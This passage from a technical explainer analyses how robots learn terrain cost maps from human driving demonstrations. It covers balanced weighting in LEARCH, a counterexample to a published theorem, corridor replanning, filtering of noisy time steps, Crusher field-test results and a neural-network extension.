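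The correction works only because the two divisors differ. In their 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues normalised differently, scaling down each demonstration's penalty according to its length so that long examples would not dominate short ones. The simplest version of this divides the planned and demonstrated counts by the same number. The field of grass then gives (20 − 24)/24 = −0.17, which is smaller in magnitude than −4 but still pushes the cost down in every round.

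Balancing also needs to happen before the counts are subtracted. In the 2009 version of LEARCH, Ratliff and colleagues put every planned cell into the training data with a target of +1 and every demonstrated cell with a target of −1, even where their features agree. For the field of grass, with 20 positive examples and 24 negative ones, an unbalanced least-squares regressor averages the targets to (20 − 24)/44, or −0.09. If each positive example has a weight of 1/20 and each negative one a weight of 1/24, the average is exactly zero. Subtracting the counts first leaves only −4, which no nonzero weight can turn into zero.

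### Fifteen detours and one informative choice

Suppose 15 people each cross a field of grass in 24 cells when 20 would be enough, and one person drives over 30 cells of road to avoid 20 cells of grass. Only the last demonstration constrains the ratio of grass cost to road cost, which must again exceed 1.5. Each update here changes the logarithm of a terrain's cost in proportion to the difference in its counts, rather than by a fixed amount as in the earlier examples.

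| What the planner does on the road driver's map | Planned cells (grass, road) | Demonstrated cells (grass, road) | Plain update (grass, road) | Balanced update (grass, road) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the grass | 320, 0 | 360, 30 | −40, −30 | +0.077, −0.077 |
| Takes the road | 300, 30 | 360, 30 | −60, 0 | −0.014, +0.014 |

The top row shows the start of training. The plain update lowers the cost of grass faster than the cost of road, so the planner increasingly favours crossing the grass and never reproduces the road driver's choice. With n detours, the plain values are 20 − 4n for grass and −30 for road, so the cost of grass falls faster only when n is at least 13.

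The balanced update raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of road, and would do so for any number of detours. With all costs starting at 1 and η = 1, three updates bring the ratio of grass cost to road cost to 1.59, enough for the planner to prefer the road. With the training handicap, the updates continue until the eighth, when the ratio is 3.4.

From then on the bottom row applies, and the balanced update starts to lower the cost of grass when it should not. The planner now reproduces the road driver's path, but the 15 detours still add 60 surplus cells of grass to the demonstrations, so grass makes up 92.3 per cent of the demonstrated cells and only 90.9 per cent of the planned ones. The cost of grass falls gradually until the handicapped planner crosses the grass again, and one larger step then restores it. The ratio settles into a cycle between about 3.2 and 3.9.

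The bias does no harm here, because the handicap keeps the ratio well above 1.5. It is also only 18 per cent as large as the correction. With more detours of the same kind, it would approach 20 per cent, the amount by which each detour is too long. Demonstrations twice as long as necessary would leave a much larger bias.

Balancing each demonstration separately would remove the remaining bias. Every detour would then contribute zero. The road driver's demonstration would contribute +1 and −1 until the planner took the road, and zero after that. Silver and colleagues instead add up the counts over all the demonstrations before dividing.

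In the paper's illustration, which uses the three example paths from the previous section, balancing raised the cost of grass by about 12 per cent overall, and the planner then reproduced the path it had missed. A change of that size can matter because the planner switches routes when the relative cost of terrain crosses a threshold. If grass cost 1.4 times as much as road on the toy map, a 12 per cent increase would bring the ratio to 1.57 and send the robot round by the road. The illustration confirms that the mechanism works on real imagery, but it doesn't show how the planner would perform on new terrain, because the reproduced path was in its training set.

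### The printed algorithm divides by something else

Silver and colleagues' 2010 pseudocode, which does not compute B(F), first subtracts the demonstrated counts from the planned ones to get U(F). It then counts the distinct feature vectors with positive U(F) and those with negative U(F). It divides the weight of each positive target by the first count and the weight of each negative target by the second.

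Dividing by a positive number doesn't change a sign, so every target keeps the sign it had in the plain update. On the field of grass, U is −4 and one feature vector has a negative value, so the weight is 4/1 = 4. The target is still −1, and the cost of grass falls by 10 per cent a round, as before. In the example with 15 detours, the targets for grass and road are both −1, and their weights drop from 40 and 30 to 20 and 15. A regressor that can fit both targets returns −1 for each, whatever the weights.

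The weights do make a difference when the regressor has to compromise, but not always a helpful one. Suppose the planned path crosses 30 cells of grass in three slightly different shades, ten of each, and the demonstration crosses 40 cells of a fourth shade. If the regressor ignores shade, it has to return one number for all four:

| Weighting | Total positive weight | Total negative weight | Regressor's output |
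|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 40 | −0.14 |
| As in the pseudocode | 10 | 40 | −0.60 |
| As in the equation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pseudocode makes the imbalance worse here because it divides the positive weights by three and the negative weight by one. After the division, the total weight on each side is the average size of U(F) on that side, and the two averages need not be equal.

On a real robot, the pseudocode may still come close to the equation. Sensor readings vary continuously, so few cells share exactly the same feature vector. Nearly every U(F) is then +1 or −1, and counting the distinct feature vectors amounts to counting the cells. If the 20 planned and 24 demonstrated cells of grass all differ slightly, the pseudocode gives them weights of 1/20 and 1/24, as the equation does. A regressor too simple to separate one patch of grass from another then returns about zero. The pseudocode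 departs from the equation when the features are coarse, such as a handful of terrain classes, because many cells then share a feature vector.

The researchers evidently intended what the equation describes. In *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning*, Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2011) explain that positive targets correspond to states on the planned path and negative targets to states on the example path, and that the two groups should contribute equally. Their pseudocode omits the balancing step, but it handles overlap between the paths differently from the 2010 version. It drops the cells both paths cross and keeps all the others, even where their features match.

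Removing shared cells helps in the example with 15 detours. Once the planner takes the road, every cell of the road driver's path is also on the planner's path and drops out. Only grass cells remain in the positive and negative examples, so balancing them gives exactly zero and removes the small bias towards a low cost for grass. Anyone implementing balanced weighting would do well to remove shared cells by location, keep the positive and negative examples separate, and divide each set by the number of cells left in it.

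### Whether the two updates can conflict

According to the theorem in the 2010 paper, the plain and balanced updates never point in opposing directions, because their dot product is zero when the planned and demonstrated counts are proportional, and positive otherwise. The dot product is found by multiplying the two updates' values for each terrain and adding the results. Balancing could change the size and emphasis of a correction, but a small balanced step would not work against the plain one.

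Two terrains are enough for a counterexample. Suppose the planned path crosses 10 cells of grass and no road, while the demonstration crosses 36 cells of grass and 24 of road. The plain update is 10 − 36 = −26 for grass and 0 − 24 = −24 for road. The balanced update is 10/10 − 36/60 = +0.4 for grass and 0 − 24/60 = −0.4 for road. The dot product of the two updates is −10.4 + 9.6 = −0.8.

The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Silver and colleagues first apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how large the dot product of two lists of numbers can be. They then substitute relations between the two paths that hold only when the counts are proportional, so they prove the claim for that case alone. The 2011 paper contains the same argument. Without the substitution, the inequality shows only that the dot product is at least

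(‖U₊‖ − ‖U₋‖) × (‖U₊‖/N₊ − ‖U₋‖/N₋),

where ‖U‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. This bound is negative when ‖U₋‖ is larger than ‖U₊‖ but smaller in relation to its total, as can happen when the demonstration is longer than the planned path and spreads over more kinds of terrain. In the counterexample it is (10 − 43.3) × (1 − 0.72), or about −9.3, which leaves room for the actual value of −0.8.

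The claim is true if both paths have the same number of cells, because the balanced update is then the plain update divided by that number. When the lengths are close, the two updates can conflict only if the paths cross nearly the same mix of terrain. For a demonstration 20 per cent longer than the planned path, the cosine of the angle between the two paths' visitation counts would have to exceed 0.996.

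However, people's detours often cross nearly the same mix of terrain as the shorter route. If the planned path has 20 cells of grass and the demonstration has 23 of grass and one of road, the plain update is −3 for grass and −1 for road, the balanced update is +0.042 and −0.042, and their dot product is −0.08. The dot product is also negative in the example with 15 detours, at −0.77 at the start of training. The plain update was lowering the cost of grass relative to road in that example, so the balanced update's conflict with it is not a defect.

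The theorem does hold for a version in the 2009 paper by Ratliff and colleagues, which divides the planned counts by ‖U₊‖ and the demonstrated counts by ‖U₋‖ instead of by the totals. The second bracket in the bound then becomes 1 − 1 = 0, so the dot product cannot be negative, and for the counterexample it is +8.9. This version also cancels the error on the field of grass. With the 15 detours, it starts by moving grass by +0.003 and road by −0.083, which raises the cost of grass relative to road.

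Dividing by ‖U‖ has a weakness that is not apparent from the theorem. The norm depends on how often exactly the same feature vector recurs. If the 20 planned and 24 demonstrated cells of grass all have slightly different features, every count is 1, and the divisors are √20 and √24. The positive examples then have a total weight of 4.47 and the negative ones 4.90. A regressor that treats all the cells as the same ground returns −0.046, about half the error of the unweighted version. Dividing by the number of cells gives zero whether or not the features repeat. Ratliff and colleagues report that the two versions gave similar results in practice, so the difference may be small compared with other sources of error.

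### Where balancing goes wrong

The balanced update becomes zero on uniform terrain, and for any demonstration whose counts are proportional to those of the planned path. Silver and colleagues write that it becomes zero in a fully unachievable case, but most unachievable demonstrations meet neither condition.

Suppose a driver crosses 24 cells of grass and 2 of mud, when the only other route has 20 cells of grass and 1 of mud. The other route is shorter on both terrains, so the demonstration is unachievable. The driver's choice says nothing about whether mud is worse than grass, and the right response would be to change nothing. The balanced update is

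- for grass, 20/21 − 24/26 = +0.029
- for mud, 1/21 − 2/26 = −0.029

Mud makes up a larger share of the demonstration than of the planned path, so its cost falls and the cost of grass rises. The planner never switches to the driver's route, and the same update repeats in every round. With η = 1 and steps proportional to the update, the cost of mud relative to grass halves about every 12 rounds. The plain update, −4 for grass and −1 for mud, lowers both costs and distorts them in the opposite direction, by reducing the cost of grass relative to mud.

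In a large training set, other drivers who steered around mud would counteract this. The danger is greatest for terrain that appears in few demonstrations, because one extra cell noticeably changes that terrain's share. Balancing each demonstration separately would not help, since the error arises within a single demonstration.

Balanced weighting can also fail on flawless demonstrations. For example, suppose the familiar driver chooses 30 cells of road over 20 of grass on one map, and another driver chooses 15 cells of grass over 40 of road on a second map. Both choices make sense if a grass cell costs between 1.5 and 2.67 times as much as a road cell.

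With all costs at 1 and the usual handicap, the alternative route has a cost of zero on both maps, so the planner picks it both times. The planned paths contain 40 cells of road and 20 of grass, and the demonstrations contain 30 of road and 15 of grass. Both sets are two-thirds road, so the balanced update is zero for both terrains. Training stops with all costs still at 1, and with these costs the robot would cross the grass on the first map.

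The plain update is +10 for road and +5 for grass. With the original loop's targets of ±1 and η = 0.1, both costs rise for the first five rounds. The planner then reproduces the second driver's route but not the first's, so the next update raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of road. After 18 updates the planner reproduces both routes even with the handicap, and the costs settle at 3.3 for road and 6.0 for grass.

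The two updates behave so differently because the handicap is a fixed amount per cell. When costs are low, it outweighs the real difference between the routes. The plain update reduces the handicap's relative effect by raising all the costs, but the balanced update cannot do this because its values add up to zero.

A simple way to avoid the stall is to shrink the handicap. At 0.1 per cell, the planner reproduces the second driver's route from the start, so only the first map needs correcting, and the balanced update raises the cost of grass and lowers the cost of road. If the steps are small, the ratio of grass cost to road cost settles between 1.6 and 2.3, where the planner reproduces both routes. Balancing each demonstration separately would make the stall more likely, because two demonstrations that require opposite corrections would then cancel regardless of their lengths.

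### What the step gives up

The plain update takes a subgradient step on the maximum margin objective, which has a single minimum when costs are linear and large weights are penalised. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues proved that small steps of constant size bring the weights quickly into a region around that minimum, and that shrinking steps reach the minimum itself, though more slowly. They also bounded the total error of a planner that learns from one map after another, provided some set of weights fits all the maps with the required margin. These proofs require every step to use a true subgradient, so they do not cover the balanced update.

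LEARCH has a weaker guarantee. Ratliff and colleagues showed in 2009 that its multiplicative step lowers the objective if the step is small enough and follows the slope exactly. In practice, plain LEARCH doesn't fully meet this condition because its regressor only approximates the slope. Balancing departs further from the condition because it can choose a direction in which the objective rises. In the example with 15 detours, a small balanced first step with learning rate η raises the original objective by about 0.77η.

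The balanced update may follow the slope of some other objective. The obvious candidate is the demonstration's average cost per cell relative to the planned path's average, which the update lowers as long as the planned path stays the same. But the planner minimises a path's total cost, not its average, so this objective can jump when the planner switches routes.

The 15 detours show that this cannot be fixed. Let g be the cost of grass and r the cost of road, with the steps applied directly to the costs, as in the linear method. The balanced steps descend −0.077(g − r) while the planner crosses the grass, and 0.014(g − r) after it switches to the road. For these to be two parts of one continuous objective, they would have to differ by a constant along the line where the planner switches, 20g − 20 = 30r. But their difference is proportional to g − r, which varies along that line. The plain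 update meets this condition, because its two parts, 40g + 30r and 60g, differ by 30r − 20g, which equals −20 everywhere on the line.

Therefore, no continuous objective produces the balanced steps, and training has no minimum to reach. It can settle, cycle as it did around the road driver's choice, or stall as it did on the two maps. Shrinking the steps over time narrows a cycle but does not restart a stalled run.

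Losing the objective also changes what an engineer should watch during training. The original objective may rise because balancing is undoing an earlier fall caused by the low cost assigned to grass, so a rise is not a warning sign. Nor does a zero update mean that the planner has learned the demonstrations. A more direct check is to remove the handicap, plan between the endpoints of each demonstration, and see which demonstrations the planner still fails to reproduce.

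## Repairing noisy demonstrations, and what the Crusher robot tests showed

Some demonstrations that a planner fails to reproduce are only a cell or two away from a good path. Suppose a driver goes around a patch of thin woodland that the robot could also push straight through. The direct route crosses 25 cells of trees. The driver's path crosses 27 cells of grass and, because of a slight steering error, 3 cells of trees at the edge of the wood. A path one cell farther out would cross 32 cells of grass and no trees. If a grass cell costs g and a tree cell costs t, the driver's path costs less than the outer one only when 27g + 3t < 32g, or t < 1.67g, so the steering error has put an upper limit on the cost of trees.

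Balanced weighting does not remove that limit. When t rises above 1.67g, the planner takes the outer path, and the balanced update is 32/32 − 27/30 = +0.1 for grass and 0/32 − 3/30 = −0.1 for trees. The cost of trees falls again, as it would under the plain update of +5 and −3. Balancing compensates for a demonstration with too many cells, but this demonstration has about the right number, and its flaw is that three of them are trees.

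### Replanning within a corridor

Silver and colleagues deal with small errors by asking less of each demonstration. They assume only that the best path runs somewhere near it. For a demonstration E and a distance β, the corridor N is the set of paths

N = {P : every cell of P is within β of some cell of E},

with the same start and goal as E. Before each update, the algorithm replaces the demonstration with the cheapest path in N under the current costs. In the notation of the linear method, the objective becomes

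O(w) = λ‖w‖² + min over P in N of w·f(P) − min over P of [w·f(P) − L(P)].

The first minimum is new. In its place the original objective had w·f(E), the cost of the demonstration itself.

The algorithm finds the replacement path with one more run of the ordinary planner. Whether a cell belongs to the corridor depends only on its distance from the demonstration, so the algorithm can block every cell outside the corridor and plan from start to goal as usual. It then updates the costs using counts of the cells on the replacement path instead of the recorded one. Each update can change which path in the corridor has the lowest cost, so the algorithm has to replan and recount every round.

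In the woodland example, a β of one cell is enough to bring the outer path into the corridor. When t is above 1.67g, the outer path becomes the replacement, and the demonstrated count of tree cells drops from 3 to 0, so nothing keeps the cost of trees down. The only remaining requirement is that 32 cells of grass cost less than 25 cells of trees, or t > 1.28g, which is a reasonable interpretation of the driver's decision to go around.

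Silver and colleagues illustrate the effect on the training map where two example paths ran slightly too close to the trees. Replanning both paths within a corridor about tripled the average cost of the trees, which was enough for the planner to match the path it had missed. In a separate illustration, balancing changed the cost of grass by only 12 per cent. The effect on trees may be larger because careful drivers rarely touch them, so a few stray cells can be the only evidence that trees have a low cost. Both paths were in the training set, so the tree illustration does not measure performance on new ground.

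A corridor doesn't help when a driver turned left around a large obstacle but turning right would have been shorter, because the shorter route lies outside the corridor. Balanced weighting has to handle that kind of error. Ratliff and colleagues suggest a variant with several separate corridors for an expert who considers two routes equally good, but the expert would have to draw both.

### How wide the corridor should be

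The corridor must be at least as wide as the driver's errors to include the better path. If it is too wide, however, the replacement can differ from the demonstration in ways that mattered to the driver. If it covered the whole map, the replacement would be the path the planner already preferred, whatever the driver had done.

The algorithm can lose information well before that point. Suppose a driver follows 20 cells of track around a bend, and the only other route crosses 19 cells of grass on the inside of the bend, close enough to fit in the corridor. With all costs at 1, the grass is the cheapest path in the corridor, and the planner, with its usual training handicap, also returns it. The two sets of counts are identical, so the update is zero and the algorithm learns nothing from the driver's deliberate choice to stay on the track. Without replanning, a single update of the kind in the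 first section would have made the track cheaper.

The same example shows why the objective is no longer convex. Let r be the cost of a track cell. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, the objective is 19g − (19g − 19) = 19 whenever 19g < 20r. It is constant throughout that region, so there is no slope to follow. Yet the objective is zero at r = 0.1 and g = 1.2, and a convex function cannot have a flat region above its minimum. In general, the cost of a fixed path is linear in the weights, but the minimum over several paths is concave. Adding a concave term can create local minima that small steps never escape, which makes the result depend on the starting costs.

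Other demonstrations can correct this one's effect. If they bring the cost of a track cell more than 5 per cent below that of a grass cell, the lowest-cost path in the corridor switches to the track, and from then on the driver's example changes the costs in the right direction. This fits what the researchers observed. Silver and colleagues accept that individual examples can lead to poor local minima, but found that the problem went away when they trained on multiple examples. Ratliff and colleagues call the minima "quite satisfactory" given more than a few examples. These observations come from one family of driving problems and are not backed by a proof.

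To choose β, the engineer trains with several widths and keeps the one whose planned paths best match demonstrations held back for validation. These demonstrations have to stay as the person drew them. If the engineer replanned them too, wider corridors would look better because they allowed more paths to count as a match. The ratio of demonstration cost to planned cost should also be computed from the original paths, since substituting the replanned ones can only lower it.

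Silver and colleagues ran this comparison twice, with corridors up to 15 cells wide on maps made from overhead imagery and up to 180 centimetres wide on data from the vehicle's own sensors. In both cases a small corridor did better than none, but the advantage disappeared as the corridor widened. On the vehicle's data, validation loss ranged only from 0.588 to 0.604 across all widths, so the best width lowered the loss by less than 3 per cent compared with the worst. Even this probably overstates the benefit slightly, because the same validation paths were used to choose the width and to measure its benefit.

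A single corridor width may not suit a whole path. Ratliff and colleagues mention corridors that narrow at pinch points, where the exact line matters, and widen on open ground. The definition of N also allows an unwanted shortcut at hairpin bends. Every cell of the replacement path must be near the demonstration, but the replacement can skip parts of the demonstration, so the planner can cross between the two arms of a hairpin where they come close together.

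### Terrain that comes into view during the drive

So far the map has been complete before anyone draws a path on it. A vehicle that relies on its own sensors sees perhaps 20 metres ahead, while its next waypoint is usually ten to a hundred times farther off, and the features of a bush change as the vehicle approaches. Silver and colleagues therefore developed a dynamic version of LEARCH, which turns one recorded drive into many examples:

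1. Cut the drive at regular time steps. At each step t, the example is the rest of the drive, from the vehicle's position to the goal.
2. Replay the logged sensor data up to t, to recover the features the robot would have had at that moment and the set of cells it could see.
3. Plan from the vehicle's position to the goal. Visible cells get their cost from the function being learned. For the rest the planner uses a fallback, such as a prior map or a constant.
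4. Add up the planned and demonstrated counts over all time steps, including only visible cells, and update a single cost function as before.

The program stores raw sensor data and recomputes the features, so engineers can change the perception software without asking anyone to drive again.

The first step is the weak point, because the rest of the drive is only a proxy for what the driver intended at time t. Suppose the goal is 300 metres ahead over ground the robot assumes to cost 1 per metre, and the driver later takes a detour that adds 60 metres to avoid a pond that is still out of sight at time t. The recorded route then costs 60 more than the route the planner chose at time t. This gap exists even if the driver and the planner agree on the cost of all the ground they can see, and changing the cost of that ground can't close it.

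Replanning repairs this too, because the corridor applies only to visible cells. Even with β at zero, the replacement follows the driver's path to the edge of the visible area and then takes the cheapest route from there under the fallback costs. In the pond example, the gap falls from 60 to zero. The update ignores unseen cells, so the main benefit is that the remaining gap at each time step now reflects a disagreement about visible terrain. Replanning also removes disagreements that arise because the driver remembers terrain beyond sensor range that the robot has no record of.

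Inside the visible area, a corridor can accommodate only small changes of plan. Silver and colleagues acknowledge in the 2011 paper that replanning cannot correct a case as drastic as the driver's late turn away from a dead end, so they delete the moments just before such a turn from the training data.

### Filtering out moments that cannot be reproduced

The filter uses the test from the section on recognising distortion. It fits an especially flexible cost function to each drive separately and looks for outliers among the remaining gaps. The filter then removes the time steps with outlying gaps, and the final training uses the rest. Fitting each drive separately avoids mixing the standards of different drivers.

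Silver and colleagues tried this on a single demonstration, from which the filter removed about 10 per cent of the time steps. The loss on the remaining steps fell from 0.532 to 0.493. The loss on separate validation drives fell from 0.596 to 0.582, an improvement of a little over 2 per cent. The drop on the remaining steps is not surprising, since the deleted steps no longer conflict with them. The drop on the validation drives is better evidence, but it comes from one demonstration. Neither paper reports a comparison that removed a random tenth of the steps, which would have shown whether the choice of steps mattered.

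Discarding data can lose useful information, so the researchers filter out single moments and try to keep the rest of each demonstration. A stricter filter would also remove paths that are too long but still show which terrain to avoid. Silver and colleagues argue that deleting an outlier loses little, because if the driver was right but the robot's sensors or planner were too crude to represent the reason, the robot could not have learned from that moment anyway. An engineer can also check the deleted steps for signs of a missing capability, such as detecting water.

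The argument is weaker for rare events. A drive may contain only one swerve around a half-hidden ditch, and if the features barely distinguish the ditch from grass, the swerve will look like an error. Filtering then removes the only example of avoiding the ditch, and the robot continues to treat the ground as safe. Filtering also misses a driver's consistent errors. A driver who always turns too wide produces similar gaps throughout the drive, so none of them is an outlier.

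### Tests that changed one thing at a time

The researchers tested their corrections on both kinds of terrain data that Crusher used. Satellite and aerial data gave a fixed map of each site before the vehicle set out, while onboard cameras and laser scanners gave a constantly changing picture of the ground nearby. For both, the researchers judged the learned costs mainly by validation loss. This loss is averaged over the planned path and ranges from 0 for a perfect match with the held-back demonstration to 1 for no match.

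For the overhead maps, each planned cell at distance d from the demonstration had a loss of 1 − exp(−d²/σ²), so a near miss counted for little. (The published formula lacks the minus sign in the exponent, which would make the loss negative.) For the onboard data, the 2011 paper refers to a simpler loss that counts only whether a planned cell is on the driver's path. This loss penalizes a parallel path one cell away as much as a path through a ditch, which may be one reason losses on the onboard data stayed near 0.6 even for the best settings.

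Three experiments isolate the effect of balanced weighting. In the first, Silver and colleagues invented a cost function, used it to plan paths between random points on a map of a real site, and trained LEARCH on different numbers of these paths. Training on more paths improved results on a large validation set, with diminishing returns. Balanced and plain weighting performed about equally well. Every path was optimal under the invented costs, so there was no excess length for balancing to correct.

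In the second experiment, experts drew the training and validation paths on overhead maps. Balancing now gave a significantly lower ratio of demonstration cost to planned cost on the validation paths. Ratliff and colleagues tested up to 40 training paths and found that a normalised update also lowered the validation loss. Their result is useful because nearly equal costs alone can make the ratio look good, but not the loss. If anything, this bias in the ratio should have favoured the plain weighting, which flattens the costs.

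The third experiment used the onboard data and tracked validation loss over 200 rounds of training. Balancing again performed better. On sensor data like this, the algorithm as printed should have behaved much like the intended one.

The simulated and hand-drawn tests support the proposed explanation, because balancing made a difference when people supplied the paths and almost none when a planner did. But hand-drawn paths also differ from simulated ones in other ways, since people contradict one another and notice things that are missing from the map. None of the Crusher papers reports an experiment that could separate these causes by starting with a known cost function and lengthening its optimal paths on purpose. Such an experiment would also have shown whether balancing brings the learned costs closer to the true ones.

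The experiments with drawn and driven paths cannot answer that question, because nobody knows what costs the people had in mind. They measure how well the planner predicts other human paths, and the people who supplied the validation paths presumably shared some habits with those who supplied the training paths. A planner that found a better route than the expert's would score worse for it. The researchers also varied balancing, corridor width and filtering in separate experiments, so the results don't show whether the benefits of the three improvements add together or partly overlap.

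### Learned maps against hand-tuned maps

The remaining comparisons tested the whole learning system against costs that engineers had set by hand. For a site of about 60 square kilometres, engineers had already trained a classifier to label the terrain in satellite imagery and chosen a cost for each class. A member of the Crusher team who had not worked on overhead costs drew the validation paths. According to Ratliff and colleagues, the loss was 0.675 with the hand-tuned map and 0.551 with the learned one, a reduction of 18 per cent. The 2010 paper reports 23 per cent, which matches how much higher the hand-tuned map's loss is than the learned map's.

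A smaller test, on two square kilometres, shows more clearly where the advantage came from. An expert spent 40 minutes labelling terrain for the classifier and another 20 tuning the costs, and the resulting map had a loss of 0.56. Drawing example paths took 12 minutes, and the map learned from them had a loss of 0.43. Silver and colleagues then gave LEARCH the same paths but only the classifier's five outputs to learn from, and the loss was 0.52. About 0.04 of the improvement therefore came from having the algorithm set the costs, and the other 0.09 from using the full set of features, which the classifier had compressed. It is unknown how much balancing or replanning contributed.

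The team also compared the maps in the field, on two courses at different sites. Crusher drove each course once with the learned map and once with the hand-tuned one, and drove the second course a third time with no prior map. To score each run, the researchers added up the costs that Crusher's onboard perception system assigned to the ground the vehicle crossed. Engineers had tuned those costs separately over several years. The fourth column is the researchers' total for each run divided by the distance driven.

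| Course and prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Cost per km | Highest cost met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 1,675 | 23.6 |
| First, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 2,216 | 264.5 |
| Second, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 2,985 | 100.2 |
| Second, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 3,652 | 517.9 |
| Second, none | 6.19 | 1.65 | 4,312 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, the vehicle drove slightly farther, but over ground whose onboard cost per kilometre was 24 per cent lower on the first course and 18 per cent lower on the second. It also avoided the worst places. On the second course, the most dangerous ground it crossed with the hand-tuned map was worse than any it crossed with no map. The onboard costs are a reasonable basis for comparison because they were not used to train the learned map.

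Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between waypoints as an independent trial and found the difference in average cost significant at the 5 per cent level and the difference in speed significant at the 10 per cent level. But stretches from the same run share the same weather and map, so they are not fully independent, and each combination of course and map was run only once.

Learned maps became the default for Crusher in 2007 and 2008. Preparing for a test took one or two hours of drawing paths, compared with one or two days of labelling and tuning, although both approaches also needed the same work to turn raw imagery into features. The abstract of the 2008 paper by Silver and colleagues gives more than 150 kilometres of autonomous driving in the conference proceedings, but more than 300 in Carnegie Mellon's record of the paper. By 2010 the vehicle had driven over 600 kilometres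 with learned maps in tests observed by the project's sponsor, and hundreds more in other field tests. These distances are good evidence that the maps were usable on difficult ground across the United States, but they don't show that learned maps were better than those made by labelling and tuning, because most of the driving included no comparison between the two.

### The onboard cost function

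Those runs were scored with Crusher's onboard cost function. In more than three years, engineers recorded 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, which Silver and colleagues estimate took hundreds of hours. To provide training data for a replacement, three operators drove Crusher by remote control in various places and weather conditions over several months. The final training set contained less than an hour of driving and covered less than 3 kilometres. This was enough because every time step is a separate example, and together they supplied hundreds of thousands of cells the drivers had chosen and millions they had avoided.

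One more repair was necessary before the learned costs worked on the vehicle. Crusher's global planner can turn freely at any point, but the local planner that steers the vehicle chooses from a small set of feasible movements. The local planner can rarely reproduce a human path in a single planning cycle, and the mismatch acts like noise in the demonstrations. Training with the global planner avoids the mismatch but gives obstacles too low a cost. A modest cost is enough to send a planner that can turn freely around a bush, because the detour is small, but a vehicle with a limited turning circle needs a higher cost to take the detour.

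Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2009), in *Applied Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Natural Terrain*, adapted the method to the vehicle's planning system by replacing each demonstration with a movement that the local planner could make. The program first learns costs for the global planner. It then scores every feasible movement by the average cost of the ground it crosses, plus a penalty for path length that favours progress towards the goal. The movement with the lowest score becomes the new example. The program uses the average because the total is misleading when the obstacle costs are known to be too low. The weight of the length penalty, like the width of a corridor, is chosen by validation.

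The team then compared four cost functions over more than 150 kilometres in all, with 295 trips between waypoints for each.

| Cost function | Commanded speed (m/s) | Turning rate (°/s) | Changes of direction per m | Motor current (A) | Emergency stops per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 6.56 | 0.107 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Learned with global planner | 3.34 | 4.96 | 0.081 | 7.11 | 0.054 |
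| Learned with local planner | 3.28 | 5.93 | 0.100 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Same, with feasible examples | 3.39 | 5.08 | 0.082 | 7.02 | 0.030 |

The costs learned with the global planner made the vehicle too aggressive, and safety operators had to stop it twice as often as with the hand-tuned costs. Training with the local planner brought the rate of stops back down. Substituting feasible examples also made the vehicle faster and smoother, with less backing up and less strain on the motors, apparently because it no longer swerved around harmless ground that the noisy costs had marked as dangerous. However, vertical acceleration was very slightly higher than with the hand-tuned costs.

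Silver and colleagues conclude that the best learned function was as safe as the hand-tuned one, but the tests produced too few emergency stops to establish this. The hand-tuned system needed 8 stops in 295 trips. The learned one needed 9 according to the rate in the 2010 paper, or 10 according to the 2011 paper. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half as many stops as the hand-tuned system to about three times as many. The gain in speed is also uncertain. The 2010 paper marks it as statistically significant, but the 2011 paper gives a p-value of 0.15 for the same two averages. This may be because the 2010 paper compared the systems waypoint by waypoint, whereas the 2011 paper treated every trip as an independent trial. The saving in human effort doesn't depend on these tests and is large, even though both cost functions relied on perception software that engineers had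 built by hand.

Nobody tested Crusher in the field with balancing or corridor replanning switched off, so the trials cannot show what either contributed. The last two rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of a repair, but that repair addresses the planner's limits more than the driver's errors.

Some of those apparent errors may have been preferences that Crusher's cost function could not represent. The function described only terrain, and a driver who takes a wide, gentle curve over uniform grass may dislike sharp turns. Without a cost for turning, the algorithm can only treat the extra length as a flaw to balance away or smooth out. Silver and colleagues suspected that missing preferences of this kind were one reason planners failed to reproduce demonstrations, and proposed learning costs for movements and terrain together. Silver's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preference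 Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains* (2010), extended the approach to driving styles and preferences among manoeuvres.

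## Handling uneven feedback when a neural network learns the cost map

Engineers designed the features used in Crusher's cost functions, so LEARCH could learn only from what those features described. A convolutional neural network can learn its own features from simple sensor statistics, such as the average height of the laser points in each cell. But it needs a lot of training data, and each demonstration gives direct information about only a thin strip of the map.

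### From visitation counts to network weights

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combined such a network with the maximum entropy model in 2015, and Wulfmeier (2018), in *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning via Imitation, Simulation, and Adaptation*, gives a fuller derivation. The network computes the cost of each cell from measurements of that cell and its neighbours, and uses the same weights everywhere on the map. Let θ stand for the weights and C(x) for the cost of cell x. Each round of training has five steps:

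1. Run the network on the sensor map to get C(x) for every cell.
2. Compute how often the maximum entropy model expects a path to visit each cell under those costs.
3. Subtract the demonstrated visits to get U(x), one number per cell.
4. Work out how a small change in each weight would change the cost of each cell, written ∂C(x)/∂θ. This is backpropagation, the standard way to train a network.
5. Update the weights by θ ← θ + η Σ U(x) ∂C(x)/∂θ, where the sum runs over all cells.

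U(x) is the same difference used to train the linear maximum entropy model. A cell where U(x) is zero adds nothing to the sum, but its cost can still change because the network uses the same weights for every cell.

The simplest network takes one cell at a time as input and has a single layer, so it is a linear cost function. Suppose it has two features, flatness and greenness. Road is (1, 0), grass is (0, 1), and a flight of stairs that no path goes near is (0.8, 0.3). With both weights at 1, the stairs cost 1.1. One step with η = 0.01 on the example of the driver who prefers road to grass changes the weights to 0.7 and 1.2. The stairs now cost 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.92. The cost fell because the stairs' features are closer to those of road than to those of grass, even though the demonstration contains no information about stairs.

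A deeper network can represent costs that no weighted sum of features can. Wulfmeier tested this on artificial maps of 32 by 32 cells with known rewards. In one test, a cell's reward depended on how many cells in its three-by-three neighbourhood had a certain colour. The network closely approximated this reward from at most 128 demonstrations, while the linear model could not represent it.

### Missing feedback and wrong feedback

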